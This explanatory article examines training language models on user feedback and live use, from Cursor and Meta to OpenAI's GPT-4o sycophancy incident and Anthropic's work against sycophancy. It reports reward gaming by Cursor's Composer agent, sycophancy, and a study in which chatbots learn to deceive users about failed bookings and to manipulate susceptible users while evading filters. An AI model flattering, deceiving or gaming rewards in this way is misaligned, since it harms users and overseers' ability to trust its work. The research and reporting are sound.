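The gains are modest, but impressive for a model that had already been through extensive post-training. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult prompts, mostly maths and coding, and two versions of Olmo3-7B changed little. The method depends on how well the model can infer what the user's message implies about its answer, which smaller models do less well.

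Training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the answers in the chats cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, because those answers came from older versions of ChatGPT and had often disappointed the user. SDPO therefore did not work merely by copying ChatGPT. The chats also required the models to evaluate ChatGPT's answers, although SDPO is designed for a model to learn from its own.

SDPO handles messages that contain no feedback well. In one example, a user asked for an e-mail to a colleague and then asked, "What is 27*4?" The question was unrelated to the e-mail, so the scores for the e-mail's tokens were close to zero. But the method cannot distinguish a good-faith correction from an attempt to manipulate the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could gradually push a model towards unsafe behaviour if it kept learning from them without other safeguards.

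### Why the studies disagree

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because they compare different things. A model that has only been pretrained improves with nearly any training on chats. Models trained on feedback scored three points higher than models given similar training without it in the 2024 study, as judged by GPT-4, and up to about six points higher in Jin and colleagues' tests. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, they did better on short questions but worse on long ones.

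Data quality also matters. Filtering greatly improved Jin and colleagues' results, and selected chats worked better than random ones for SDPO. Liu and colleagues trained on what an imperfect detector had labelled as complaints. Their result is good evidence against using feedback with so little screening, but weaker evidence that feedback is useless.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the AI judges, which their tests showed often miss corrections that only the user's complaint made possible. When the large model revised answers containing planted errors, the judge preferred the version written without the complaint 37.8% of the time and the version written with it 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. The complaint had led to more fixes, but the judge seemed to favour improvements in style over corrections of substance.

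This probably explains part of the result in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, which used a reward model to compare answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with and without the user's complaint. The answers written with the complaint scored higher in only 19% of comparisons when the reward model was given just the original request, but in 48% when it was also given the complaint. Scoring them without the complaint, which showed what the user wanted, clearly put those answers at a disadvantage, but they did no better than the others even when it was included.

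Biased judging is a less convincing explanation for the lower WildBench scores. Those came from new requests, with no earlier complaint for the judge to overlook, so the test should have been fair to a model that had learned to follow instructions better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training too, but they tested only revisions. SDPO provides some evidence that does not depend on a judge's taste. After training on selected chats, Qwen3-8B improved by about one point on both IFEval and MMLU-Pro, where software checks the answers.

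A more basic difficulty is that a correction can be right for one user and wrong for another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a model to sort real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who makes the same request. A human reader agreed with 86% of the classifications they checked. A complaint such as "I said YES or NO only" applies to everyone because the chatbot failed to follow an instruction in the original request. "No, I meant per month" does not, because it adds a detail the request left out.

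Jin and colleagues deal with this by training the model on each correction together with a summary of that user's preferences, so what the model learns from one user need not fully apply to people with different tastes. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 36% preferred concise answers and 50% detailed ones. SDPO can also adapt a separate copy of a model to one person. In a test with simulated users, a copy adapted over 50 exchanges beat the original more than 85% of the time.

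For a model that everyone shares, the best lesson from the shop owner's correction may be to ask which period the user wants. Rewriting and SDPO are poorly suited to teaching this, because the model revises or scores its original answer after the user has specified the period, when it no longer needs to ask.

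## Products that retrain on live use

The companies behind the largest chatbots publish little about how conversations change their models. Two other products are much better documented. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, uses what programmers do with its models' output to retrain those models, sometimes several times a day. Meta used people's chats to improve its AI characters, with eight public releases between August 2024 and April 2025.

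### Accepted and rejected code

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Whether the programmer accepts each suggestion is implicit feedback that doesn't have to be inferred from a follow-up message. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on these choices. At the time, the model was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

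A suggestion that the programmer doesn't want is a distraction, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

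0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, which is better than showing nothing. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, so training teaches the model to leave it out. The real rule is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 and accept about 38% of them, which is again about 30. The benefit was that they had 21 fewer bad suggestions to dismiss.

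### One full cycle

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues therefore trained Composer on real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes their training cycle, which the table compares with the one Nie and colleagues describe at Meta.

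| Step | Cursor's Composer | Meta's AI characters |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Programmers work with the current version | People chat with the current version |
| Log | Cursor collects billions of tokens of use | Meta collects millions of chats, filters them and keeps a varied sample |
| Score | Software turns users' reactions into rewards | Paid raters compare answers, and reward models learn from their choices |
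| Train | Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning |
| Test | Automatic tests, including Cursor's own coding benchmark | Automatic tests, attempts to provoke unsafe answers, and a week-long live comparison |
| Release | As often as every five hours | About once a month |

Suppose the shop owner asks Composer to add a sales report to the shop's website. Composer writes a daily report, the owner types "no, I meant per month", and Composer replaces the code. Software could score the first edit as a failure because the owner complained and the code was replaced. Cursor combines that score with scores from a great many other sessions to update the model, since single reactions are too noisy to learn from. If the updated model passes the tests, other users could have it the same evening.

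In a live A/B test, which gives different users different versions, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor does not give the starting rates or margins of error. If 20 in every 100 responses had led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a 3.13% drop would bring that to about 19.4.

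### What Meta measured

Meta wanted people to use its characters more. It measured use by what Nie and colleagues call engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the share of periods, such as days, in which the average person used the characters. Depth is the total use per person among people who used them at all.

Depth alone can be misleading. Suppose half of a group sends 10 messages a week and the other half sends 50, for an average of 30. If the lighter users all leave, the average rises to 50, although nobody is writing more. Breadth would fall, so using both measures is more informative.

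For each comparison, Meta usually gave the new version to a random 10% of traffic for seven days while another 10% stayed on the old one. Seven of the eight public releases increased engagement. The table shows two of the most successful and the one that failed.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

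If people had been using the characters on 1.4 days a week, version 14 would have raised that to about 1.5. A week is long enough to detect such a change but too short to show whether people tire of the new version. Neither measure shows whether the chats benefited users.

Meta used software to check chats for identifying information before raters or training systems received them. It capped each character's share of the sample at 3% so that a few popular ones would not dominate. It also kept the chats for testing separate from those for training, and tracked habits such as long answers and stock phrases. Each new version had to pass automatic safety checks and a review by people who tried to make it misbehave. After version 12 learned the quirks of its reward model, the team also treated an unusually high reward score as a warning.

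### Why old logs lose their value

A log records users' reactions only to the model version that wrote the answers. Suppose users complained that the old model gave daily totals when they wanted monthly ones. The updated model gives monthly totals, but it combines January 2025 and January 2026 into one total. The old logs contain no complaints about that mistake because the old model never made it. Further training on those logs would only make the model less likely to give daily totals.

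Cursor also needs fresh data for a mathematical reason. To train Tab, it estimates how a small change to the model would affect the model's average reward, and the estimate is valid only for suggestions that the current model produced. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version to users to collect valid data for the next one, which took an hour and a half to two hours in 2025. Developers can partly correct for older data by giving more weight to answers that the new model is more likely to write than the old one, but they still have no user reactions to answers that the old model never gave.

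Meta tested the value of fresh data by training two copies of the same model, one on prompts from chats with the latest version and the other on prompts from chats with earlier versions. The copy trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. Both copies wrote new answers during training, so the difference came from the conversations used as prompts.

Reward models go out of date too. A reward model that Meta trained on data up to October 2024 chose the answer raters preferred in only 55.7% of November's comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. A model trained with November's data as well got 72.5%. The older comparisons were still worth keeping, because later reward models trained on both old and new data did well on both.

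The drawback of fresh chats is that they contain the current model's bad habits. In one experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model so it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, some of which a previous version had written. A habit can therefore grow from one release to the next even if no user or rater has rewarded it. Meta now also cleans up the prompts.

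### How Composer exploited its reward

Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. This can happen without any intention to cheat. Each penalty for a failed attempt makes similar attempts less likely, and the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so outputs that are never penalized become more likely. Cursor solved the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

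The second exploit was harder to spot because it looked like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. A question is often right, as with the shop owner's vague request, but nothing in the reward made another question worse than an edit. Without a correction, Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward of zero for doing nothing keeps bad suggestions off the screen, but a similar rule in Composer let the agent avoid work.

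Meta found the opposite bias in thumbs-up reactions. People often waited for the final answer to give a thumbs up instead of giving one to a clarifying question, so a model trained to predict these reactions favored long answers over clarifying questions. Meta did not use the predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because of this bias and partly because thumbs up, like hearts, often came at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

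Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users want the work done and will object. That is true when users notice a failure and the reward counts it. Neither exploit met both conditions at first, and Cursor discovered the excess of questions through monitoring.

### Less time to catch a bad update

At its fastest pace, Cursor could release 33 versions of Composer in the seven days Meta spends on one live comparison. Automatic tests can run in minutes or hours, but they detect only the faults their designers thought to measure. A coding benchmark might show no decline in an agent that still writes good code but asks too many questions. Other faults take time to appear. If the shop owner's monthly report works until the new year and then adds the figures for two Januaries together, the edit will have counted as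 a success for months, and many later versions will have trained on the same kind of mistake.

A short cycle has some safety advantages, because each update can be small and a developer can replace a bad version the same day. It also keeps the data fresh, which reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour too far on evidence from an older model. With its slower process, Meta had a week of real use to see that version 12 was worse, but it also had to wait longer for every improvement.

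Cursor may have to slow its retraining as its agents take on longer jobs. Composer's users typically react within an hour of a suggested edit, but someone who leaves an agent running in the background may not return for several hours. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on these jobs to be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging finished work.

### How far this applies to general chatbots

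These cases show that a company can retrain a widely used model on live behaviour within hours, and that this can improve the behaviour the company measures. They aren't evidence that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini work this way. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid raters' work and released new models every few months. This description comes from a competitor, but it fits the little that those providers disclose.

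A code editor also provides better evidence than a chatbot, because it can record whether the programmer accepted a suggestion and whether the code was still there later. OpenAI has no comparable record when someone copies a query out of ChatGPT.

Meta's characters are closer in form to a general chatbot, but they are meant for sociable conversation. Version 7 scored lower than the Llama model it started from on tests of difficult maths (50.5% against 68.0%) and programming (66.6% against 86.0%). Meta built that version before the public launch, so public chats did not cause the decline, but the lower scores show that training for sociable conversation can weaken other skills.

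Most of the published gains do not isolate the effect of users' data. Meta's releases changed several things at once, and one of those changes, image generation on request, raised breadth by 1.7% on its own. Cursor's live comparison did not include a version given the same amount of extra training on data from another source. The best evidence is Meta's test of fresh prompts against old ones, but it compares two sets of user chats rather than training with and without them.

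### Coding assistants and office software

Cursor's training data comes from people who have turned off its Privacy Mode. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to store and train on their code, prompts and actions in the editor. With the mode on, Cursor promises never to train on a user's code.

The company receiving the data can also change. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had acquired it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the product is now Grok Build. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that staff had looked into whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, but the existence of an investigation does not establish that any had.

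Since 24 April 2026, GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, has been able to train on data from users of its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, unless they opt out. The change applies to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, but not to Business and Enterprise, and earlier opt-outs still count. GitHub gave users 30 days' notice in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), published on 25 March.

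The data from Copilot includes prompts, suggestions that the user accepted or changed, the code around the cursor, file names and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub says it does not use private repositories (stored code projects) "at rest", but code that Copilot processes while someone works in one can become training data. GitHub reports that training on Microsoft employees' data raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, but does not say by how much. It also does not say how often it retrains, so this is evidence of wider data collection, but not of retraining as often as Cursor does.

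Companies use Atlassian's Jira to track tasks and its Confluence to share documents. Atlassian previously used a customer's data to improve only that customer's own service, according to its *Data contribution FAQs*. Since 17 August 2026, it has used such data to improve its products for everyone, including by training search models on common search terms. Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI* lists the default settings, which depend on the customer's most expensive plan.

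| Plan | Metadata | Content such as pages and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Free or Standard | On, with no opt-out | On, with an opt-out |
| Premium | On, with no opt-out | Off |
| Enterprise | On, with an opt-out | Off |

Atlassian's "metadata" includes phrases and topics that the company extracts from conversations with its chatbot, Rovo, if they are common across many customers. Atlassian removes names and e-mail addresses and leaves out rare phrases, so "vacation policy" could be included but a secret project's name should not be. An administrator makes the choice for the whole organisation, and employees who use Rovo have no separate setting. Government customers and some others with strict compliance rules are exempt.

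Business customers of the big chatbots usually have training off by default, but at Atlassian even a company paying for the Standard plan has to opt out. In *Understand data contribution*, Atlassian makes an unusually strong promise to customers who opt out. It will delete their content from its improvement datasets within 30 days and retrain any models trained on it. The page gives no deadline for the retraining, and Atlassian may keep data that it has combined across customers for up to seven years.

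## How training on user approval changes a model's behaviour

The provider of a general chatbot often knows only whether users seemed pleased with an answer, whereas a code editor can record which suggestions its users kept. If reinforcement learning rewards that approval, it will mostly encourage helpful answers, because people usually like help. But people also like praise and agreement, and they often can't tell that a confident answer is wrong, so the same training also encourages the model to flatter users, agree with them and give wrong answers confidently.

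The best-studied result is sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. It is hard to measure because agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count, so a tester first has to know whether the user was right.

### How a small preference for flattery grows

Suppose the shop owner's monthly query adds January 2025 and January 2026 together. The owner writes, "January is my best month by far, so I'm doubling my order. Good plan?" The chatbot could congratulate the owner and call the plan smart, or it could point out that the query counted two Januaries as one. Suppose 60 of 100 people who compare these answers prefer the first, because it is warmer and they haven't noticed the mistake.

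Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60–40 preference for the flattering answer gives it a score 0.41 points higher than the other answer. If the chatbot gave the flattering answer 30% of the time before training, how often it does so afterwards depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| Drift penalty (β) | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
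| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

As with the daily and monthly queries, a weak penalty turns a modest majority into near-unanimity. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general formula for the shift:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of flattering answers before training, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the flattering answers, m₀ is its average over the correct answers, and Z is its average over all answers. If β is 1 and the correct answer's score is 0, m₁ is 1.5, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.15. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.15, or about nine percentage points, as in the first row.

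Moderate training changes little if the chatbot almost never flatters to begin with, because the factor p(1 − p) is then close to zero. With the same scores and penalty, a 1% share of flattering replies would rise only to 1.5%.

Training can also reduce flattery when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer flattering answers by 55% to 45% in nine comparisons out of ten, but reject them by 95% to 5% in the tenth. Flattering answers then score 0.11 lower on average, because the strong rejection in one comparison outweighs the mild preference in the other nine. Gentle training would therefore make the chatbot flatter people less.

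Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the right answer, then had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Training on preferences can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on what the raters rewarded.

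### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the harm, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

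OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, the company said the update had combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory had also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

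This is good evidence that thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI had the training records and some reason to play the problem down. It does not show how much they contributed, because neither of OpenAI's accounts compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs-based reward.

The update had passed four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good, but none tracked sycophancy |
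| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Did not block the release |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Live comparison | Thumbs, choices between answers, and usage | The small group of users seemed to like it |

The live comparison had the same weakness as the training because OpenAI used thumbs up both to reward the model and to judge whether it was better. Agreement can please users during the few days a comparison lasts, regardless of how it affects them later.

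The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not asked the testers to test for it, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to good metrics than to the testers' vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when live comparisons look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its first account, it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let users choose among several default personalities. Its contractors on Project Lily have since trained ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. Cox notes that various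 lawsuits allege that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to several users' suicides. These allegations concern GPT-4o more broadly, not only the few days when this update was live.

### What a model can learn from simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when approval is the only reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings with KTO, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process. They did this in four kinds of situation.

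| Situation | What pleased the simulated users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit or plan | To encourage it |
| A ticket booking that fails behind the scenes | Hearing nothing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Taking the risk and enjoying it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
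| A political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had at first shown almost none in most of these situations. Larger models, from Google's Gemma 2 family, showed the same pattern.

In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into two groups. The susceptible group, whose backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, approved of harmful encouragement, while the other group rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the susceptible group, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating nearly everyone else properly.

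Conversations contain clues about who is writing, so training can make a harmful answer more likely only when those clues suggest a susceptible user. The chatbot then gets approval from both susceptible users and everyone else. If it had to give the same answer to 10,000 people, the disapproval of 9,800 would outweigh the approval of 200. The clues did not have to be explicit, since the result held even when the background did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

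Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training, up to 75% of the total. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly from the training data, regardless of how users had rated them. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter was less likely to flag this as harmful.

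Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also often failed to detect the change. Scores often barely moved when all the simulated users were susceptible, and they matched the original model's when 2% were.

The experiment had no real users, and the researchers call the advice scenario unrealistic. They trained the model until approval stopped rising, with no other reward to counterbalance it. OpenAI, by contrast, combines many signals, and Meta decided against using predicted thumbs up directly in reinforcement learning. The study is strong evidence of what a model can learn from approval, but it doesn't show how often commercial chatbots have learned it.

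Users can also give misleading ratings on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a single user can exploit feedback to change a model for everyone who uses it.

### Winning over an audience

A later experiment trained models on approval from a simulated audience rather than from individual users. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between competing texts, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. They measured five kinds of harmful content in each model's output. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful.

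Some of the increases sound larger than they were. The share of one model's posts containing disinformation rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. The share fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other model, while misleading claims in that model's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%.

El and Zou trained the model on simulated customers, but the training also made its sales pitches more appealing to real people. When shown some of the pitches, people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

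### How much sycophancy comes from ratings

These experiments show that training on approval can make a model worse, but two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that ordinary preference data only partly explains sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to check whether people had chosen the more agreeable of two answers, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

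| Collection | Who judged | Gap overall | Gap when the user's moral or personal claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors, on their own questions | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. But visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured answers that backed them up when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, because they believe the mistake in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena result fits this idea, but the three collections also differ in their topics and the answers compared, so they do not test it properly. If the idea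 is right, training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a chatbot's users would be riskier than training on the judgements of paid reviewers who read someone else's chat.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examines at which stage of training sycophancy appears, using three tests on three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the most sycophantic datasets all came from the supervised stage.

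These results count against the common view that human ratings are the main source of sycophancy. However, larger models already trained on preferences had written much of the fine-tuning text, which could have passed on some of the effect of ratings. The three models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the study did not test a reward based on live users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, like the one OpenAI added. Its findings are compatible with OpenAI's account, in which one preference signal restrained sycophancy and another encouraged it.

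Some sycophancy comes from information about the user in the prompt rather than from training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving 14 already trained models a profile of the user just before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points on average. A user who opts out of training still gets the same model as everyone else, including any sycophancy it learned in training. Turning off memory, which supplies this kind of profile, might do more to reduce the sycophancy they see.

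### The case for using real conversations

Real conversations can also make a model safer by revealing problems that the developer's staff did not think to look for. OpenAI did not find the fault in GPT-4o during testing, but found it after two days of monitoring real use, including user feedback. The company also admitted that it had not made personal advice a main focus before the episode, although many people had started using ChatGPT for it.

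Real users' requests are also more varied than those in some paid collections. Jin and colleagues scored the variety among 500 requests from each of three datasets. WildChat, which contains real users' requests, scored 0.865, compared with 0.751 for HH-RLHF and 0.848 for HelpSteer2, another widely used dataset. The lead over HelpSteer2 is small, so a well-designed paid collection can come close. Users' complaints can also add useful information, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI graders often miss the faults that users point out.

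Providers also use chats to train the filters that detect misuse, which is why Anthropic keeps the right to train on flagged chats even after a user opts out. This reasoning is sound, because people trying to get around a safeguard will do things its designers didn't imagine. But neither Anthropic's notices nor OpenAI's similar exception for security work includes figures on how much real chats improve detection.

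The evidence is better for reducing flattery. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a study of a million conversations from March and April 2026, about 38,000 of which asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships. People pushed back against Claude's answers in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% of the others. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't.

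Anthropic identified the kinds of pushback that led Claude to give in, such as large amounts of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial conversations with the same patterns. During training, Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for the model. The company then tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the reduction came from the new training data, because much else had changed between the two models.

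In this case Anthropic used users' chats as test cases and as patterns for new prompts, but did not use their approval as the reward. Someone who argues until Claude agrees that their partner is to blame might well click thumbs up. A reward based on those clicks would count the reply as a success, but Anthropic's grader should mark it as a failure. The same chat can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on how the developer uses it.

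### Where current models stand

Developers have reduced sycophancy but not eliminated it. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A chatbot that had learned to find fault with everything would give bad advice to a shop owner with a good plan.

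Other models do much worse on tests designed to provoke agreement. Yang and colleagues studied three small open models, whose finished versions sided with the user's stated opinion about 92% to 94% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The models also abandoned correct answers 43% to 68% of the time when a user objected. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier test of 11 models, which protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more than people did and backed whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts.

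These figures cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 9%, which covers ordinary requests for guidance rather than prompts written to tempt a model. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. This has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far, but it is a reason to check test results against real conversations.

An average can also obscure large differences between topics or users. Anthropic's overall rate was 9%, but the rate in conversations about spirituality was 38%. If a chatbot were sycophantic in every conversation with the most susceptible 2% of its users and never with anyone else, its overall rate would be about 2%.

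## What remains in the model after a user opts out or deletes

Opting out or deleting a chat doesn't change a model that has already been trained on that chat. The provider can find and remove a stored chat because it is a separate item in a database. But training on the chat makes tiny adjustments to a very large number of the model's parameters, and these mix with the effects of the rest of the training data.

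Suppose the provider trains on the shop owner's chat in a batch with 999 others. The software works out how to make all 1,000 texts slightly more likely, and moves one parameter from 0.5000 to 0.5003. Nobody records how much of that 0.0003 came from the owner's chat. Even if someone did, subtracting that amount later would not undo the chat's effect, because the adjustments for every later batch depended on the changed value.

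### What providers promise to remove

A user who wants a chat gone may mean the log, any copy in a training dataset, or the chat's influence on a model.

| What the user wants removed | What providers promise | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The log | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days | Logs it must keep for security or legal reasons |
| The training copy | Anthropic will not use a deleted chat for future training | At OpenAI, copies already de-identified and unlinked from the account |
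| The influence on a model | Neither company promises to remove it | Whatever the model learned |

The OpenAI entries come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and the Anthropic entry comes from Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Anthropic's promise is stronger because it makes no exception for de-identified copies. But Anthropic also removes account identifiers before training and doesn't explain how it would then match a deleted chat to its training copy.

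### Testing what a model has kept

Memorisation means that a model has stored particular training text in a form it can reproduce. It is narrower than influence, because a chat can change a model slightly even if nobody can recover any of the chat's text from it.

Extraction tests check for memorisation directly by giving the model the start of a training text and seeing whether it produces the rest. Google's version, described in *VaultGemma* (2025), prompts the model with 50 tokens and compares its output with the next 50 tokens of the text. A match can also occur without memorisation, because any competent model will close an open bracket in a line of code. Careful testers therefore run the same prompt on a control model that was not trained on the text.

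Researchers had shown by 2021 that people could extract training text from a language model just by querying it. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) summarises later findings that memorisation grows roughly with the logarithm of the model's size, the number of copies of a text and the length of the prompt, so going from one copy to ten adds about as much as going from ten to a hundred. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation. But Google also found that memorisation fell with each generation of its open Gemma models, and credits changes in how it built and trained them.

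A chatbot may have memorised a text even if it doesn't recite it. Training a model to behave as an assistant makes it less likely to continue a passage word for word. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers got around this by fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's API, then extracted pieces of New York Times articles from it.

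Membership tests check only whether a text was in the training data. They work because training on a text makes the model assign it a slightly higher probability. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect. They re-ran the last part of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open one-billion-parameter model whose training data is public. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to include in training. They compared the result with the developer's original run, which had included none of these documents.

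One appearance in the training data made each token of a document about 2.2% more likely on average. This makes a 100-token passage about nine times as likely, but its probability is usually still so close to zero that nobody would ever see the model write it. The membership test caught only 3.8% of documents that had appeared once, or 8.8% with a refined score, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents.

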